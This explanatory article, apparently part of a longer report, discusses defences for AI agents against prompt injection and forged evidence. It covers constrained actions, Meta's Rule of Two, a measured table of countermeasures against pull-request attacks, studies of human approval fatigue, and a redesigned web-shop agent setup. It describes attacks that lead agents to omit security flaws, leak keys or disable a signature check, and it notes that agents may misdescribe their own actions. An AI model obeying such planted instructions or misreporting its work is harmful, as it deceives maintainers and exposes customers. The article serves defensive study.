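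Agents in GitHub Agentic Workflows can't write to the repository directly. They submit structured requests, such as a comment to post or a pull request to open, and GitHub holds these until the agent has finished. Ordinary code then rejects any kind of request the workflow's author did not allow. It also enforces limits, such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and unwanted web addresses. GitHub's *Threat Detection* also scans for injection attempts, leaked secrets and malicious code before a separate job with its own permissions applies whatever remains.

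These checks limit the kinds and number of changes the agent can make, but they can't establish that a change is right. In GitLost, Levi extracted private text through a comment, a permitted kind of output. A secret scanner wouldn't flag an ordinary README, because it contains no password or token.

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) applies the same idea to security alerts. The model chooses from a closed list of responses, and code turns its choice into a fixed command after checking every argument. In live attack tests, this stopped commands aimed at the wrong target or departing from the intended response. A closed list would also prevent most of the harmful remedies in the telemetry attacks, since nobody would put a malicious package source on it. But if the list includes blocking an address, a forged alert can still get an innocent visitor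 blocked, as happened with DenyHosts.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) helps an operator choose between these limits. If a job needs all three of untrustworthy inputs, sensitive access, and the power to change things or communicate externally, Meta requires approval by a person or "another reliable means of validation".

Meta gives three examples. A travel assistant reads the web and holds a customer's private data, so a person confirms each booking. A research assistant can browse freely because it runs in a sandbox with little private data. An internal coding agent can change production systems, but software filters its inputs by author.

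The rule also reduces the harm from false evidence because it limits access, although Meta designed it for prompt injection and lists agents' own mistakes among the risks it doesn't cover. The coding agent in the last example avoids most forged reports of either kind, but only because it doesn't read what strangers write.

The web shop's agent has all three properties, so under the rule somebody would have to approve its repairs, often at night, when most of the shop's faults turn up. Meta acknowledges that background jobs are hard to fit into the rule when human approval is disruptive or ineffective.

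### What GitInject's countermeasures cost

Isbarov and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off for agents that review pull requests. They tested each countermeasure on five honest review tasks and on the nine of their attacks that arrive through a pull request, running each case five times.

| Measure | Useful tasks kept | Attacks still succeeding | What got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything |
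| Don't store the repository's token on the runner | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | Four corrupted reviews, theft of the Gemini key, the cost attack |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | Four corrupted reviews, the cost attack |
| Remove Markdown files from the contributor's code | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | Two attacks in the pull request's description, the cost attack |
| Author check | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | Nothing in this test |
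| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything, though the agent can't merge the change itself |
| Token, tool and Markdown measures together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | One corrupted review, the cost attack |
| Those three plus the author check | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | Nothing in this test |

The token measure is a one-line change to GitHub's standard step for fetching code. It had no drawbacks in these tests, and Isbarov and colleagues recommend it to every repository that uses the step, with or without an agent. Restricting tools blocked the remaining credential thefts, but one legitimate task needed a shell. Removing Markdown files eliminated the hostile configuration files, but it also removes legitimate documentation. Some agents load instructions from other kinds of files, which the researchers did not test.

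Four of the nine attacks got the agent to leave a security flaw out of its review. Restricting the agent's tools can't stop this, because the agent never runs a forbidden command. An ordinary program can't detect the omission either, because a review of code with no flaw would also contain no warning. Even if the agent can't merge code, a maintainer who trusts the review may merge the flaw by hand.

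The author check stopped all nine attacks because no attacker was on the list of trusted authors. It refuses service to outsiders but doesn't make the agent harder to deceive, so a hostile configuration file that a maintainer had already merged would still work. The score of four useful tasks out of five is also a poor guide to how useful the agent would be in a project whose contributions come mostly from strangers, since most of them would lose the automated review.

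All nine attacks used planted instructions, and some also included false claims. The table therefore doesn't show how well these measures would work against a report that only misstates a fault. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so nobody tried to adapt them to get around the measures.

### When a reviewer can catch a forged diagnosis

Human approval is useful if the reviewer can get information that the agent doesn't have. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary usually can't. If the agent accepted a forged error as real, the summary presents the false cause as a finding, sometimes with true details that the agent added. The summary would read much the same if the diagnosis were correct, so it is almost no evidence that the diagnosis is right. The reviewer can still reject an action that no fault could justify, such as publishing a token, or a claim that contradicts something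 they already know.

To catch a more plausible forgery, the reviewer has to check a fact that would be different if the diagnosis were false, without relying on the agent or the stranger. The shop's developer could make a test purchase or run a recent genuine payment notice through a copy of the signature check. An engineer asked to approve a downgrade could look up which security holes the newer version fixed. These checks take a few minutes, which is a lot to ask of someone who has just been woken by an alert.

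Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the display matters when people decide on an agent's requests. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions, and half of the requests broke a restriction that the user had set. In one example, the user wanted an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent had built the attached file from raw invoices.

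| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

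The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Even with the best display, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They may have been more alert than reviewers at work, who see far fewer unsafe requests.

Hossain and colleagues took the evidence from a separate monitor that recorded what the agent did, because an agent may misdescribe its own actions. The monitor would help less against a false diagnosis, because it would correctly link the proposed repair to ten errors in the shop's feed, and those errors would look like support for the repair. The display would also have to show that anyone could have sent the errors.

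### Approval fatigue

People also pay less attention as the number of requests grows. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

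Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated checker that replaces most of the prompts, and the testers were not working on their own code. But other research suggests that approvals do become a habit. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. Some incidents involved both.

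Asking users fewer, larger questions may help. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests, though many of those rejections may be about preference rather than danger. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that running commands in a sandbox cut the number of permission prompts by 84%. An agent may depart from an approved plan, but according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. Software would therefore have to hold the agent to the plan.

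A clearer display doesn't always improve accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but did not make them more accurate. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) were often highly confident even when they missed faults in an agent's work, partly because they ran generic checks that could not reveal those faults.

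Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment. It would probably do worse against false evidence, because a user may want a faulty check turned off during an outage. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Undoing a wrong repair

Operations agents often misdiagnose faults even when nobody is deceiving them. *SREGym* (2026) tested them on live systems, and their diagnoses were correct between 38.1% and 72.6% of the time. An operator therefore needs a way to limit the damage from a wrong repair, whether or not an attack caused it.

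One safeguard is to make repairs reversible. STRATUS, a research system described in *POLAR* (2026), saves the system's state before each repair and keeps a list of the actions it takes. It then measures how severe the problem is and keeps or undoes the repair. In *SREGym*, STRATUS running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired more faults than any other agent, which the researchers attribute to its ability to undo a failed repair and try again.

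*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) proposes stricter limits for agents that respond to security incidents. When the agent works alone, it can take only reversible actions, such as ending a login session, and it must supply a script that reverses each one. It also tries each action on a simulated copy of the network first. Irreversible actions, such as wiping data, need a person's approval.

Automatic undoing works only if a bad repair makes the measurement it relies on worse. Turning off the shop's signature check causes no errors, so if the stranger then stops sending forged errors, the error count falls and the software keeps the change. A stranger could also keep sending errors after a correct repair to get it undone. The shop would do better to use a measurement that strangers can't influence and to test for the harm directly, for instance by checking after every repair that it still rejects a forged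 payment notice.

Some effects also can't be reversed. *Parallax* (2026) gives sent e-mails and requests to outside services as examples. Turning the signature check back on would not recover goods the shop had already shipped.

A staged roll-out sends a change to a small share of customers first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from changes that visibly break something, but a weakness with no visible effect can pass every stage. Rate limits cap how often an agent can act or how much it can spend. They work well against repeated restarts and the cost attack, but not against an attack that needs only one action, such as turning off the signature check. A stranger might also use up the limit with false alarms, so that the agent can't respond to a real fault.

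### The web shop's agent, redesigned

The shop's two developers could replace their single agent with three, each with its own job.

A triage agent sorts the public issues. It has no shell or secrets and can read only the public repository. It returns one label from a fixed list, and ordinary code applies that label to the issue that started the job. The developers set a daily spending limit.

A second agent handles errors and alerts at night. It reads them through a filter such as AIOpsShield, and it can ask the payment company for recent totals and make a test purchase. It has no deployment token and can only restart a service, return to the previous release or wake a developer. Code limits it to two restarts a night and blocks a return to any release that lacks a security fix. After each action, an automatic test checks that the shop still rejects forged payment notices.

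The night agent still has all three properties in Meta's rule, because it reads strangers' text, sees private data and can change the shop. The developers would have to decide whether the short list of actions and the automatic tests count as reliable validation.

A coding agent writes fixes from descriptions that a developer writes after checking the report. The agent works on a machine without secrets and can only propose changes. A separate release job holds the deployment token, downloads its libraries afresh and shares no cache with the agents. This job starts only when a developer approves the release in the deployment service, which strangers can't write to. Changes to the signature check, the login code or the list of libraries also need approval from the other developer, who must reproduce the fault without relying on the agent's explanation.

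This design prevents some useful repairs. If the payment company changes its key at night, the checkout stays broken until a developer wakes up and installs the new one. Several attacks also remain possible.

| Attack | What a stranger could still achieve |
|---|---|
| A planted instruction or false claim in an issue | A wrong label, which could hide a security report |
| Many very long issues | Costs up to the daily limit, and no sorting after that |
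| A flood of false errors or failing requests | Two needless restarts, a return to an older release, or a developer woken for nothing |
| False evidence in a field that the filter misses | A wrong choice among the night agent's three actions |
| A false bug report that a developer believes | A harmful change to the shop's code |

The false bug report is the most serious of these attacks because it could still expose every customer to a weakened version of the shop. The stranger would have to deceive both developers, including one who has tried to reproduce the fault, to get a change into the most sensitive code, but a single developer's mistake would be enough for the rest.
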